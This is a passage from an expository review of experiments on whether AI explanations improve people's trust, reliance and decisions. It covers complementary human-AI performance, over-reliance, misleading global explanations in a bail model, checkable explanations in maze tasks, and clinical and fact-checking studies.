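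We can put the results for trust and decisions on one scale. If Atf and Lewis's correlation came entirely from experiments with two equal groups, it would correspond to an effect of about 0.40, more than four times Haag's 0.09 for decisions. The 0.40 probably overstates how much explanations raise trust, since some of the correlation may come from people who rate everything about a system highly. Experiments that measure both trust and decisions in the same people are better evidence, and they don't always show the same pattern.

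### Better than the person or better than both

A person using a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when the pair does better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this was not typical. In the experiments they analyzed, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

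Some arithmetic shows why complementary performance is hard to achieve on yes/no decisions. Let p be the share of the model's recommendations that are right, a the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and b the share of wrong ones that the person rejects. The person's accuracy is:

pa + (1 − p)b

This is higher than the model's accuracy, p, only if (1 − p)b is greater than p(1 − a), which means the person must correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting right recommendations. If the model is right 80% of the time, right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so the person must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Someone who rejects 5% of the right ones must reject more than 20% of the wrong ones to improve on the model.

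People who know the task well have a better chance of doing this. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their experiments. When people were better than the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, people working with it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion, which is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

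Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to both. Their comparison is less direct than Haag's because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks, participants and models. They acknowledge that explanations might help with some types of AI and not others, and that they had too few experiments to test this.

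The comparison with the better of the two also isn't always relevant. Where the law requires a person to make the final decision, an organisation can't use the model alone, so explanations would be worthwhile if they improved that person's decisions at all. The direct comparisons suggest that they usually improve them very little.

### Why people accept bad advice along with good

An explanation could fail to help because people ignore it or because it persuades them too well. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found evidence of the second problem. Their participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some got the model's advice with its confidence. Others also got explanations, such as highlighted words from LIME or reasons that human experts had written. Schemmer and colleagues give the accuracy of each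 group:

| Task | No advice | Advice with confidence | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 87.5% to 89.5% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91% to 92% |
| Law school questions | 58% | 69.5% | 68% to 70% |

The last column gives the range across several styles of explanation. People who received the model's advice did better than both unaided people and the model alone, a result called complementary performance. Showing explanations along with the model's confidence score hardly improved their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong, which led to about as many extra errors as extra right answers.

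Explanations often make people more likely to follow advice, but not always. In the insulin experiment, people followed the advice more often when it came with an explanation. Explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed the advice in two of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues summarize, one with anchors and one with highlighted passages in online comments.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict whether others earned more than $100,000 a year, and reported that showing the model's confidence was enough to improve accuracy. Explanations improved people's understanding of the model, in tests and in their own opinion, so people can evidently learn something about a model from an explanation without making better decisions.

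People who accept bad advice may not have read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw a local explanation of which facts about the student had mattered, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who were shown the instruction missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

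People were less careless than the hidden instruction suggests. It came with the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read the explanation. People generally took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Skipping the explanation in such cases saves time, but it also makes explanations unlikely to reveal errors that the person and the AI share.

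The 283 people in the analysis improved from 65.5% correct to 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so they did no better than they would have by copying it. Those who decided in under two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20 seconds (75.1% against 66.8%). People probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this doesn't mean that reading explanations makes decisions worse.

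In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments that tested a global explanation. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients, which were the same for every apartment, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the coefficients of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow the model more when that would have helped them, and they were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

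This matters because the explanation was perfectly faithful and people had demonstrably learned from it. Someone who can work out the price a model will give an apartment may feel that the price makes sense, even though checking the arithmetic only shows that the model followed its formula.

### Global explanations that mislead

In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the effect of global explanations chosen to win trust rather than to describe the model honestly. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which people with legal knowledge would consider unacceptable. They then gave such people different sets of rules that closely imitated the model's outputs. Some sets mentioned race and gender, while others replaced them with acceptable features correlated with them. People were much more willing to trust the model after reading the sets that left out race and gender.

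An explanation can agree with a model in most cases and still hide what the model bases its decisions on. Suppose a model refuses bail to every member of one group and grants it to everyone else. If 95% of the group and 5% of other people live in a certain district, the rule "refuse bail to people from that district" agrees with the model in 95% of cases but never mentions the group. A reader who sees that figure would have no reason to doubt the rule.

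The rules accurately show which people the model tends to reject, but they give the wrong reason, and a fairness judgment depends on the reason. A local counterfactual that changed only a defendant's group would reveal that the model's decision depends on group. But whoever selects the explanations could choose counterfactuals that change other features, so local explanations can be manipulated in the same way.

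Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment shows that trust can rise when an explanation gives people less relevant information. It measured trust in the model, not decisions about defendants, so it doesn't show how many bad decisions such an explanation would cause.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, rather than simply being bad at resisting advice. Suppose a study pays 12p for each right decision, as Cau and Spano's loan study did, and the advice is right 80% of the time. Someone who always follows it earns an average of 9.6p per decision. Perfect checking would raise this to 12p, a gain of only 2.4p, so many people would reasonably not bother.

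Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the AI's advice easy enough to check. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Checking an answer in a large maze is hard, but a highlighted path makes it easy to see whether the suggested route crosses a wall. In difficult mazes, explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance. They made little difference in simple mazes, which people could solve anyway, and explanations that were hard to follow were less useful. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for being right.

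This is the best evidence against the view that explanations merely persuade. It also suggests that many other experiments may have found no benefit because their explanations did not make the answer easier to check.

Fok and Weld (2023) argued more broadly that an explanation helps someone do better than the model only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer, and that explanations rarely do this. The approved loan applicant's Shapley chart gives her high income +0.30 and her existing loan +0.05. Both numbers can be correct even if she never repays the new loan. The loan officer can check that they add up to the score, but he can't tell from the chart whether the score is right. A longer local explanation or a complete global one would have the same problem.

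Still, people can learn to doubt a model without verifying any of its answers. Ribeiro and colleagues' students lost trust in the wolf classifier when they saw that it relied on snow, although the explanations didn't prove that any one animal was a husky. That discovery would help someone decide whether to use the classifier, and perhaps prompt them to be careful with winter photographs. It would be less useful for classifying one animal in the snow, which might still be a wolf.

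An explanation that people can check also doesn't help if they don't check it. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could have compared the AI's list of ingredients with the picture of the food, but they caught fewer of its mistakes than people who saw example plates. Vasconcelos and colleagues could reasonably reply that checking the ingredients still leaves the harder job of estimating the fat. But their theory is only testable if researchers measure how much effort checking takes before they know whether an explanation worked.

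*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the field should put verification ahead of after-the-fact explanations. Verification here means that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Fok and Weld instead want users to be able to check the individual answers they are given. Expert testing could establish that a loan model is right 80% of the time, but a loan officer would still have to decide which predictions to reject.

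Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be a readable model and there would be no black box left to explain. This is a fair objection to global surrogates, but it doesn't apply to every local explanation. A counterfactual can be exactly true of one applicant without explaining the rest of the model.

### Breast cancer scans and fact checking

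Two recent experiments tested explanations on tasks where people could look at the evidence themselves. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis. Later stages added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally markings for areas of high and low confidence. Each stage had ten images, and the AI was 81% accurate overall.

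The researchers tested the effect of these stages only on mental demand and stress. Mental demand hardly changed, but stress rose significantly when the system began to show the tumour's location (p = 0.015). Everyone went through the stages in roughly increasing order of detail, so fatigue could have contributed to the rise in stress.

Rezaeian and colleagues compared trust and accuracy across images for which the AI displayed different levels of confidence. Low confidence reduced trust (p = 0.023). The increase in trust from high confidence was not significant (p = 0.169), although they state in their abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance.

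The evidence for over-reliance is also doubtful because the paper's table seems to contain a misprint. It lists a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020), and a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence as far from significant (p = 0.675). For both results to be right, the first estimate would have to be over 30 times as precise as the second, although precision is about equal for the other outcomes. Swapping either the two p-values or the two falls in accuracy makes the precision nearly equal here too. If the p-values were swapped, accuracy fell significantly only on images where the AI was unsure, probably because those images were difficult. If the falls were swapped, accuracy fell much more with high confidence than the researchers report. The paper doesn't show which correction is right, and neither would show whether explanations improved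 diagnoses.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to imagine they were about to publish assessments of factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict and its certainty, then either used the verdict or decided that the claim needed more research. One group got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third got neither. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. The model was right about half the claims.

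| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether these were right or wrong. In all three groups, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Explanations also had no effect on trust, so this experiment doesn't fit the idea that they raise trust without improving decisions. But people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the verdict alone.

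The last column suggests that the explanations may have saved people some reading, since those who had them opened fewer documents and judged the verdicts about as well. This agrees with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which an explanation is useful if it reduces the effort of checking. People who stopped looking at the documents could be misled by a wrong explanation, although some participants said that they spotted errors by comparing the explanations with the documents.

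Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence lets people judge an AI's output successfully. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, more than anything else. But every group had access to it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. The researchers also changed the task after early participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI.

Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also followed it more (a correlation of 0.425), but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Average trust and reliance were similar in all the groups, so the two results can hardly both be right. This experiment is therefore poor evidence of how trust and reliance are related.

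### How much of this evidence is about local explanations

Nearly all the evidence on decisions concerns local explanations. Schemmer and colleagues compared explained and unexplained advice using data from 11 experimental groups. Two saw only confidence scores. The other nine saw anchors, highlighted words, Shapley values, similar cases or other reasons for the advice on a particular case, and none seems to have had a global explanation alone. The explanations that Bansal, Spillner, Vasconcelos, Warren and Rezaeian and their colleagues tested were local too.

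Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, but this result doesn't show whether local and global explanations differ, because one of the types combines local feature attributions with global feature importance. Haag also left out experiments in which people had no explanation during the task, which would exclude tutorials like the one on fake hotel reviews. Tutorials suit global explanations, since people can study a global explanation once and then apply it to many cases.

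Researchers would have to agree on what counts as global before they could pool results for local and global explanations separately. Haag describes explanations by similar cases as global, and Rezaeian and colleagues classify SHAP as global, although both methods usually explain one output at a time. Atf and Lewis don't separate local from global explanations in their results on trust.

Only a few experiments have directly tested global explanations, including those on apartment prices and bail and the comparisons of local and global explanations by Wang and Yin and by Burkart and colleagues. According to Papantonis and Belle, Wang and Yin found that local explanations improved people's scores on tests of understanding, while global ones improved how well people thought they understood. If that holds more widely, global explanations may be more likely than local ones to make people overconfident,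 but nobody has pooled enough experiments to say whether they also lead to worse decisions.
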